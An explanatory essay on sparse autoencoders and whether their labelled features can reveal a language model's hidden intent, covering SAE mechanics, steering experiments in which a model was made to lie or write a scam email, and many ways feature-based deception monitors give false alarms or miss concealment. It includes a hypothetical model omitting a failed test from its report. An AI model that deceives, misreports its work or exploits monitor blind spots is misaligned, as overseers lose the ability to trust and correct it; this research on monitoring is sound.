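# Reading a language model's intent from sparse autoencoder features

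## Sparse autoencoders, features and what would count as intent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can recognise. Each part, called a *feature*, is inactive on most text and active on a particular kind, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or code with a security hole. People or other language models then give the features short labels. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internal parts.

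Some features have labels such as "deception", "secrecy" and "manipulation". If one of these features is active while a model writes a polite, harmless-looking answer, a safety team would want to know whether the model has a hidden intent. Whether they can infer this from the feature depends partly on engineering and partly on what it would mean for a language model to intend anything.

### Activations and superposition

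A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list at a token and the lists at earlier tokens, then adds the result to that token's list. This running total is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats the process on the longer text.

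An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer and one token. Researchers also use the word for how strongly a single feature is active at a token. Anyone who runs the model can record its activations, but interpreting them is harder.

A single neuron in a language model can respond to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. These neurons are in the part of each layer called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so someone who sees it active learns very little.

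The standard explanation for such mixtures is the *superposition hypothesis*. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction in the space of possible activations and lets the directions overlap slightly. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. The overlap causes interference, because when one concept is present, the activation also points slightly along the directions of others. But most concepts are absent from most text, so overlapping concepts rarely occur together, and the network gains more from representing extra concepts than it loses to interference.

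In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in a network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more of them, using overlapping directions. Five directions spread evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each of its two neighbours, and any method that reads features from directions has to account for this overlap.

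Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and researchers have since returned to the question. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of mixed neurons, and estimates that most neurons in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, have one main function. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAE features do. If they are right, researchers may not need an autoencoder to study the MLPs. They would still need to find the meaningful directions in the residual stream, because its individual coordinates have no special status. Inferring an aim from a labelled unit is equally hard whether the unit is a neuron or a feature.

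### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is designed to undo superposition by expressing a given activation as the sum of a few directions. Bricken and colleagues developed the version below. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) pursued the same idea in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

Write x for an activation. An *encoder* turns x into a much longer list f, with one entry for each feature:

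f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

A *decoder* then rebuilds the activation from that list:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector b_dec is a baseline, the reconstruction that remains when no feature is active. The encoder subtracts it first, so features describe differences from the baseline. Each row of the matrix W_enc belongs to one feature, and multiplying by it gives a score for how well the activation matches that feature's pattern. The bias b_enc shifts each score up or down, and a negative bias keeps weak matches from activating the feature. ReLU replaces every negative score with zero, so a feature is either off or on at some positive strength. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction. The reconstruction x̂ is the baseline plus the sum of each active feature's direction multiplied by its strength. The full set of features is called the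 *dictionary*.

Some papers leave b_dec out of the encoder. This doesn't change what the encoder can compute, since W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc equals W_enc x plus a constant. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a technical paper from Google DeepMind, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) subtract b_dec during training and fold it into the encoder bias afterwards. They also call the learned units "latents", to distinguish them from the concepts that the language model is presumed to use. That caution is sound even for those who prefer "feature", because a unit in the dictionary is a guess about the model that can be wrong.

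Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activations (8 billion in the work of Bricken and colleagues):

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The squared error on the left measures how far the reconstruction falls from the original. The penalty on the right is the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The autoencoder could shrink every entry of f and lengthen the columns of W_dec to match, which would lower the penalty and change nothing else. Researchers prevent this by holding the columns at length 1 or by weighting each feature's penalty by the length of its column.

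Neither term in the autoencoder's training loss measures meaning or what the language model does next. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and have no structure worth reading. Trained features are often recognisable, but this is an empirical finding that researchers have to check for each feature.

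The reconstruction is also incomplete, and the missing part evidently matters a good deal. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 and ran the model with the reconstructions in place of the original activations. It then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

One common variant, the *TopK* SAE, which Gao and colleagues used, drops the penalty and keeps only the k highest-scoring features at each token. Another, the *JumpReLU* SAE from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), sets a feature to zero unless its score passes a learned threshold, and leaves scores above the threshold unchanged. In the five-feature circle, for example, plain ReLU either keeps the stray 0.31 as a false positive or, with a bias of −0.31, removes it but lowers the real feature's score from 1 to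 0.69. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 gives the correct scores of 0 and 1.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) presents the *Matryoshka* SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activation using only its own features. It is meant to reduce *absorption*, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one has taken over its role. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a feature for female words in a dictionary of 300 features. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily" because a separate Lily feature had absorbed that case. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption because it is lower when one feature is active than when two are.

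### Other tools for reading activations

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that researchers train on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, to detect a property from a model's activations. They have to choose the property and collect examples of it before they can train the probe, but they can train an SAE without doing either.

*Steering* means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. With an SAE, researchers often *clamp* a feature, which means holding it at a chosen value, such as five times the highest value they have seen it take. Clamping a feature to zero is an *ablation*, and tests what the feature was contributing.

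A *transcoder* is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation, so it models what the layer computes. Researchers can use transcoder features to draw an *attribution graph*, which shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

An *activation verbalizer* is a language model trained to describe an activation in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one together with a second model that has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains the motive, which is that an SAE's output is still complex and takes a trained researcher to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) take a related approach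 in *Activation Oracles*, training a language model to answer questions about another model's activations.

### Where the hope of reading intent came from

The idea of watching for particular features is as old as the method. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues listed it among the things a good decomposition would allow, and mentioned safety-relevant features as a possible target. But their model had only one layer and no use outside research.

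In May 2024 the same group applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

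The team searched these dictionaries and found features they labelled as secrecy, influence and manipulation, treacherous turns, self-improving AI, and biding time while hiding one's strength. The text that activated these features was mostly about people. The treacherous-turn feature was highly active on a passage about a company that breaks its promises once a takeover is complete, and on another about a platform that introduces advertising once it dominates its market. The feature for biding time responded to text about an army not yet strong enough to fight. Templeton and colleagues did not find this surprising in a model trained on many stories of betrayal.

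Steering produced more striking results. When the team clamped the secrecy feature to five times its maximum, Claude wrote in its scratchpad, a space for working through a problem, that it would lie to the user and keep a secret. In an experiment closer to ordinary use, the team asked Claude to forget a word, which a model of this kind cannot do while the word is still in its context. Claude claimed to have forgotten it. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the team clamped that feature to twice its maximum, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not really forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

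This result made lie detection by features look possible. But the team already knew the claim was false when they looked for features that were active at that moment. The feature they noticed was labeled "dilemmas", so someone watching only for "deception" could have missed it.

Templeton and colleagues also had a reason to prefer features to probes. In a few cases, they built a probe direction from the same handful of examples they had used to find a feature. They could not interpret any of these probe directions from the text that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as expected. They only tested probes made from very few examples and left open whether the advantage of features would matter in practice.

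They warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different, and that the existence of a deception feature establishes only the first. They also wrote that the work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". An active feature for dangerous AI also does not imply that the model has malicious goals, because Claude might use it to explain that its makers trained it to be harmless.

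The hope persisted despite the warnings. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of a large public set of SAEs and transcoders, presented the tools as a way to see what models are "thinking about". Google DeepMind's more technical post on the same release, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, mentioned that the team had given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

### A working definition of intent

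Suppose a model summarises a contract and leaves out the clause on early termination. The summary reads well and contains nothing false. The model may have treated the clause as unimportant, failed to connect it with the rest of the contract, or left it out so that the reader would sign. The summary would be the same in all three cases, so the reason to examine the model's internals is to find out which one occurred.

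Here, intent means an aim that the model represents and that guides its actions, so that changing the aim would change the actions. In the contract example, the aim is represented if something in the activations stands for getting the reader to sign. It guides the model if it affects which clauses go into the summary. The last condition is met if replacing this aim with the aim of informing the reader, and changing nothing else, brings back the missing clause. If the clause stays missing, the omission had another cause.

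The definition requires neither consciousness nor malice, and it requires less than most philosophical accounts of intention do. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, studied a model that had been trained to play Taboo, a game in which it had to lead the user to a secret word without saying it. Such a model has an innocent aim that involves concealment.

### Four steps from an active feature to an intention

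Suppose a feature labelled "concealment" is active while the model writes the summary. An observer can conclude that the model intended to hide the clause only if the dictionary contains the concept, the label is right, the feature affects behaviour, and that effect counts as the model's own aim.

Reading intent from features requires a dictionary that contains the relevant concept. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. Finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training Claude did. The text they trained the dictionary on also contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. A dictionary may therefore have no feature for the relevant kind of concealment, or may have a general concealment feature that misses some cases, as the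 female-words feature did not respond to "Lily". Nothing alerts the observer to these gaps, so the observer learns nothing from not seeing a concealment feature.

Inferring intent from a feature assumes that its label is right, but a label normally summarises only the passages on which the feature is most active. Templeton and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features that they had picked for being straightforward. Strong activations fitted the labels well and weak ones less so. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature becomes active when its concept is present, which monitoring also depends on. In the contract example, a weak "concealment" activation might come only from a confidentiality clause.

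**The feature affects behaviour.** An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations faithfully, regardless of their downstream effects, so its dictionary will include information that the model represents but does not use for the current output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated each active feature in turn and ranked the features by their effect on the answer, "Sacramento". Only three of the ten most strongly active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The Los Angeles Lakers feature, one of the five with the largest effect, ranked 70th by activation strength. They called the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that the most active features need not be the ones that most affect the output.

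Steering a model by clamping a feature far above its normal range shows that the feature's direction can produce a behaviour, but not whether the feature produced that behaviour at its ordinary strength on a particular prompt. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Claude wrote racist abuse, but they noted that this did not mean it would do so in normal operation.

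For a feature to show intent, its effect on the output must reflect the model's own aim. When asked how to synthesise methamphetamine, Claude began its reply with "I" and was about to write "cannot". By the team's estimate, the feature that contributed most to "cannot" was a general one for harm, active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse. The dictionary contained the concept, the label fitted, and the feature influenced the output, but it contributed to a refusal, so an observer who inferred harmful intent from it would have been wrong.

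### The user's intent, the topic and the model's aim

A feature labeled "harm" or "deception" may reflect a user's harmful intent, a topic the model is representing, or an aim of the model. The label does not specify which, and people who discuss these readings often fail to distinguish them.

A model has to represent a user's bad purpose to refuse well, so an active harm feature can be a sign that the safety training is working. It may also help a company find customers who misuse its product. Harm features more often reflect the topic of the text than the user's purpose. Google DeepMind illustrated its 2025 release with a feature for online scams that was active on phrases such as "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam" while a model explained how to identify a fraudulent email. Even questions about the model itself can activate features for alarming topics. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude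 about itself and removed the features that also responded to a question about the weather. The most active remaining features included ones for destructive AI, entrapment and ghosts.

The practical way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would have to change for the feature to go quiet. Three invented cases, each with the same "concealment" feature active, show the difference:

| What the feature reflects | Example | What would make it go quiet |
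|---|---|---|
| The user's intent | A user asks how to hide savings from a spouse's divorce lawyer, and the model declines | A different purpose on the user's part |
| A topic | A novelist asks for a scene in which a character hides a letter | A different subject |
| The model's aim | A model leaves a failed test out of its report so that the user will accept the work | A different aim in the model, with the request and the subject unchanged |

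Real conversations combine these. Templeton and colleagues got Claude to write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do, by clamping its scam-email feature. If a user had obtained the same email by tricking the model, the user's purpose would have been fraudulent, the topic would have been fraud, and the model would have been writing text meant to deceive a third person while being open with the user.

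## How features get their labels and how labels go wrong

Nobody can label a dictionary of 34 million features by hand, so language models write most of the labels. An observer who sees "concealment" beside an active feature is usually reading a model's summary of a few dozen passages.

### The labelling procedure

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much older model. Later procedures for SAE features mostly build on theirs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues set out a typical version in a collection of research notes from Google DeepMind:

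1. Run the model on a large body of text. Collect the passages on which the feature is most active, samples from each lower band of activation, and random passages on which it is inactive.
2. Show these to a language model and ask what kind of text activates the feature. The answer becomes the label.
3. Give a language model the label and a mixture of activating and non-activating passages, without revealing which are which. For each passage, it estimates the feature's highest activation on a coarse scale.
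4. Compute the rank correlation between the estimated and actual levels. It is 1 if both put the passages in the same order, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave a labelling model 40 passages per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked. They estimated that labelling a million features this way would cost $200.

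They also introduced cheaper ways to score a label. In *detection*, a model reads the label and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether the right tokens are marked in each passage. In *simulation*, the older method, it predicts the activation at every token, which can cost 30 times as much. Even detection and fuzzing cost about $600 or $700 per 100,000 features, roughly 30 times as much as writing the labels. The scores match people's judgement of labels, but only roughly. When people rated the labels of 81 features, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

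### A feature with the wrong label

Suppose that a feature responds to betrayal in fiction. Betrayals in stories usually involve deceiving somebody, so its strongest passages are full of deceit, and the labelling model sensibly writes "deception". A second model then sees only that word and predicts activation levels from 0 to 10. The passages and numbers here are invented:

| Passage | Actual level | Level predicted from "deception" |
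|---|---|---|
| The steward who had sworn to hold the gate opened it to the enemy at midnight. | 9 | 8 |
| Mara wept with her brother, then sold his hiding place to the king. | 7 | 6 |
| In the film, the safecracker tells his partners the job is off and leaves with the money. | 4 | 7 |
| Simmer the lentils for twenty minutes. | 0 | 0 |
| The home side won with a late penalty. | 0 | 0 |
| Hold the power button until the printer restarts. | 0 | 0 |
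| Before the whole court, the general tore off the king's badge and rode out to join the rebels. | 8 | 1 |
| Prosecutors said the accountant had hidden the losses from auditors for six years. | 0 | 10 |
| The inquiry found that the dealer had advertised crashed cars as accident-free. | 0 | 9 |

The rank correlation is 0.94 on the first six passages, which makes the label look excellent, but it is 0.19 on all nine. A large enough test would probably include a passage like the one about the general, because the feature is strongly active on it. The test probably wouldn't include passages like those about the accountant and the dealer, because the feature is inactive on them and random samples of ordinary text seldom involve fraud. Someone has to suspect the rival label, "betrayal in fiction", and write passages for which the two labels predict different activations.

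A safety team that trusted the label would get a false alarm when a novelist asked for help with a chapter and would miss a model's lie about a car.

### Why the strongest passages mislead

The passages that activate a feature most strongly are the clearest examples of what it responds to, but they are a narrow sample. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from these passages with labels written from passages at all levels of activation. Labels from the strongest passages were more specific and better at ruling out text on which the feature was inactive, but worse at recognising text on which it was weakly active. Labels from the wider samples scored better on average but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Testing labels from the strongest passages only on other strongly activating passages misses their errors on text that activates the feature weakly.

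A label can also be wrong about passages that people have already examined. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) had a model write new text from each label and checked whether that text activated the unit. One unit responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labelled "belt", which was too broad to produce text that activated it. The label still did well on two tests that used existing text, because the passages that activated the unit did contain the word. Among labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found many units that had high simulation scores but were also strongly active on text unrelated to their labels. This problem was worse in the top 10% of units by simulation score than in the rest.

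Some features activate on text that has no simple description. Paulo and colleagues found one such feature in Gemma 2 9B, which makes the model write words related to reputation. The meaning of a feature that represents an aim could well be clearer from what the model writes next than from the text that activates the feature. A plan that a model follows through a long conversation would also be hard to recognise in a passage of 32 tokens.

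Weak activations are harder to interpret than strong ones, and Templeton and colleagues give several possible reasons. A feature's strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. The feature may activate weakly on related ideas. The autoencoder may have separated the features badly, or overlapping directions may be interfering with each other. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low strengths. For a monitor, a weak "concealment" activation could therefore mean that the model has probably detected concealment, that it has detected something similar, or that it has detected neither.

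Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about this, because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They also found that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without much harm to the reconstruction. Ignoring weak activations is reasonable when describing a feature, but a monitor that does so will miss any real warnings among them.

### Precision and sensitivity

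A label can fail in two directions, and a good result in one says little about the other:

- *Precision* is the probability that the text fits the label, given that the feature is active.
- *Sensitivity* is the probability that the feature is active, given that the text fits the label.

The feature is active on four of the nine invented passages, and three of those four involve deception, so its precision is 3/4. Five of the nine passages involve deception, and the feature is active on three of them, so its sensitivity is 3/5. On the first six passages alone, both would be 1.

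The usual tests can badly overstate sensitivity because activating passages are far more common in them than in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, but they note that activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text. Suppose a label fits 95% of the passages that activate a feature and 5% of those that don't. On a balanced test, it is 95% accurate. But if 1,000 of 10 million ordinary passages activate the feature, the label fits 950 of those and about 500,000 others, so the feature is active on only 0.2% of the passages that fit its label.

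Measuring sensitivity directly requires text that matches a feature, and Templeton and colleagues found it hard to generate such text without bias. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided labels. They collected 15 activating passages for each feature, had GPT-4.1-mini write 10 new passages like them, and counted how many of the new ones activated the feature.

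They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 features they tested did well. But of the 1,347 with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, they had people who did not know where each passage came from rate 62 that had failed to activate their feature. The raters judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that did activate the feature.

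Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in all seven SAE designs they compared, including the Matryoshka design, which is meant to reduce absorption. Researchers who train a larger dictionary in the hope of finding a missing deception feature will therefore get features that are, on average, active less reliably.

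These figures are probably optimistic for monitoring. Tian and colleagues left out features that were too rare to provide 15 passages in 2 million tokens, and features that often went inactive in shortened passages. The excluded features made up 79% of the million-feature dictionaries and could easily include features for rare kinds of misconduct.

The method also tests a feature on text like the text that already activates it. GPT-4.1-mini would write more betrayals in fiction, so the betrayal feature would do very well, and the test would not reveal that it is inactive on fraud. Tian and colleagues chose this design to avoid blaming a feature for a bad label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, has the same aim. But someone who watches for "deception" depends on the label as well as the feature. When Tian and colleagues added automatic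 labels to the instructions in early trials, the new passages activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

### Scores for a whole dictionary

Researchers often judge a dictionary by the average score of its features. Smith and colleagues argue that a plain average can be misleading because it weights every feature equally, regardless of how often each one is active.

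Their extreme case is a dictionary with M features for activations of N dimensions, where M is much larger than N. All but N of the features each respond to one particular pair of adjacent tokens, so they are easy to label. The remaining N have no recognisable meaning, but they alone reconstruct the activation. The dictionary therefore explains almost nothing about the model, even though most of its features have excellent labels.

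To correct for this, Smith and colleagues weight each feature's score s by p, the fraction of tokens on which the feature is active:

plain average = Σ s / M

weighted average = Σ p s / Σ p

Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 features, of which 99,000 are token-pair features that score 1 and the rest score 0. The plain average is 0.99. If each token-pair feature is active on one token in a million and each of the others is active on every token, the average weighted by how often each feature is active is about 0.0001. The weighted average is the expected score of a feature picked at random from those active on a random token, which is closer to what someone sees when they inspect a model at work.

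In real dictionaries, Smith and colleagues found that more frequently active features had lower interpretability scores at every sparsity level they tried. When they changed the training penalty to discourage very frequent features, the weighted scores tended to improve. But they were unsure whether this was progress, because the frequent features may represent something real that nobody has learned to interpret, or the new penalty may just split them into rarer features that are just as hard to interpret.

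Weighting is a good correction when judging how much of a model's ordinary activity people can read. It doesn't help much in checking a label such as "treacherous turn", because a feature that is active on one token in ten million contributes almost nothing to the weighted average, whether its label is right or wrong.

The scores of individual features are also less stable than the averages suggest. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring on two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When they changed only the random draw of passages, stable differences between features accounted for at most 0.35 of the variation in scores under any scoring method, and close to zero under simulation. Under most methods, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. If a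 team picks the highest-scoring "deception" feature in a dictionary, that feature may therefore have scored highest only because of which passages were drawn.

Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with people's ratings, but van der Ben and colleagues found it unreliable under every change they made. The latter team tested at most 267 features per condition and always used the same scoring model, so the exact figures may differ in other set-ups.

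### Good scores from untrained models

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing. If labels for its features still score well, high scores can't be evidence that an SAE has found something a model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights, then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE.

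The fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. Fuzzing is unreliable for individual features, but Heap and colleagues were comparing averages, and detection gave similar results. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual list of numbers, so a repeated word got different numbers each time. Scores fell almost to chance.

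One possible explanation is that even a model with random weights turns the word "nature" into the same list of numbers each time, and some trace of that list survives through the layers. An SAE can turn that trace into a feature that is active on "nature", which is easy to label. A commenter made this argument in an online forum thread whose title likens the result to the "dead salmon" study, which cast doubt on much brain-imaging research. Other replies pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had already tried random weights in a one-layer model in 2023. The researchers found many features for single tokens, and others active on snippets of text with no pattern they could understand.

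Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this reply. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features there are more abstract. In random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores don't show SAEs finding anything extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

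The reply defends SAEs well, but it doesn't justify relying on the scores. If features that respond to single words score as high as features that represent abstract ideas, a feature labelled "deception" could score high and still mostly detect the word "lie". Even an untrained transformer, which has no aims, could have such a feature.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. A model using the labels distinguished activating from non-activating passages with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for a normal SAE. The restriction is looser than it sounds, because such a direction can still have a component of 0.6 along something the SAE has learned, and the encoder was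 trained as usual. In a stricter version with a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 70%. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check how many of them an SAE could recover. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while explaining 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, so an SAE may miss a rare feature such as one for an intention to deceive.

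## False alarms from features that respond to words and topics

An active "deception" feature may reflect the topic of a text rather than an aim of the model. A text *mentions* concealment if concealment is part of its subject, as in a fraud report, a villain's speech or a refusal to forge a receipt. It *enacts* concealment if it keeps its reader unaware of something the writer knows and the reader would want to know. Some texts do both, but mentions are far more common in the text that models process and generate, so they are the most common source of false alarms.

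Researchers often count it as a success when one feature responds both to examples of a concept and to discussion of it. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to code with security holes and also to abstract discussion of security holes, and they presented this as a sign that the features are abstract. The same breadth is a drawback in a monitor, which has to distinguish a lecture on security holes from an attempt to insert one. In later work on real misbehaviour, Anthropic filtered out transcripts in which a model was only reading about a concept.

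Some features are narrower still and respond to particular words, whatever the text is about.

### A test of "reasoning" features

The most detailed study of this problem concerns reasoning, not deception. Several research groups had found features that were much more active on written-out reasoning than on ordinary text, and called them reasoning features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such features respond to the reasoning itself or to the phrases that accompany it, such as "wait" and "let's break this down".

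They set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be active on reasoning about many subjects and much less active on other text. It must stay inactive on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning. It must remain active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

To find candidates, they took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages of general text, each cut to 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation in every passage and computed Cohen's d:

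d = (average on reasoning − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

They kept the 100 features with the largest d. Among these, d averaged between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset, so the features separated the two kinds of text fairly well. But the two kinds also differed in vocabulary, tone and subject, and a large d doesn't show which difference a feature responds to.

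For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most and inserted three of them into ordinary passages. They placed the tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or substituted them for other words. They also tried inserting short sequences of tokens. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and used whichever insertion method had the largest effect.

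In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of candidates became more active. That range includes any statistically significant rise of at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If only rises of at least 0.8 count, the range is 23% to 66%. Further runs, with three more models and two other ways of ranking features, brought the total to 22 configurations and widened the overall range to between 43% and 96%. In the two Gemma 2 models among them, no more than 8% of candidates reached the 0.8 mark. (The first version of the paper, from January 2026, reported 59% to 94% across 20 configurations.)

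Average activation can exaggerate the effect of the inserted tokens. In one configuration of Gemma 3 12B, the candidates' average activation rose from 417 to 550 when Ma and colleagues inserted the tokens, close to the 558 they measured on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. A few very active features evidently dominate the average, and for a typical candidate the inserted words explain only part of the response. Of the main configurations, this one had the fewest word-driven candidates, so the words may explain more elsewhere.

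Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to help examine 248 candidate features from the main configurations that barely responded to inserted words. Gemini generated a hypothesis about the pattern each feature responded to, based on the tokens and passages that activated it. It then wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased strongly activating passages, keeping the meaning but changing the wording. The text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half its highest value on reasoning. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below 5% of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three false positives and three misses.

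None of the 248 features qualified as genuine. One feature in Gemma 3 4B responded to the phrase "First, I need to". It was active on a passage about wiping crumbs off a table and inactive on a reworded passage about dividing nine cookies among three friends.

The score of 0 out of 248 is less conclusive than it sounds because the test is easy to fail. A handful of failures among dozens of purpose-written texts is weak evidence of how often a feature would be wrong on ordinary text. Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One "non-reasoning" passage has a narrator planning an escape through a ventilation shaft, although Ma and colleagues count deliberate planning as reasoning. Some paraphrases state a conclusion and drop the steps that led to it.

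Their small steering experiment doesn't settle the matter either. They amplified three features, one at a time, and accuracy on two benchmarks either stayed the same or fell. Amplifying one feature cut accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, but the intervention may simply have disrupted the model.

The study establishes that a large difference in activation between two kinds of text is poor evidence for what a feature represents. Ma and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out reasoning features that other methods might find, or reasoning spread across many features.

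### Why sparsity favours stable cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect word detectors. Suppose that an activation during some behaviour is

x = a·v + b·g

Here v is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The behaviour is b·g, where g varies at random from one occasion to the next. The vector g spreads evenly over m directions, all perpendicular to v and to each other, and its squared length averages 1. Suppose also that the dictionary contains all of these directions.

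A sparse code then has to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the feature strengths. Because the directions are perpendicular, it can treat each one separately. If the activation has a component c along some direction, the best strength f minimises

(c − f)² + λ|f|

For positive c, setting the derivative to zero gives f = c − λ/2, and any component smaller than λ/2 becomes zero. The code therefore represents the cue with strength a − λ/2. The behaviour's component in each direction is typically b/√m, which shrinks as m grows. When this component is well below λ/2, the code omits nearly all of the behaviour.

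With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue keeps a strength of 0.75, or 56% of its squared length. The code keeps about 42% of the behaviour's squared length if the behaviour varies over 4 directions, and about 0.2% if it varies over 100.

In general, with u = λ√m/(2b), the squared length that the code keeps from the behaviour is on average at most

b² · √(2/π) · (1/u) · e^(−u²/2)

TopK autoencoders have a similar problem. If they keep the K largest components, on average at most a fraction (K/m)(2 ln(2m) + 2) of the behaviour survives. For K = 50 and m = 10,000, this bound is 11%.

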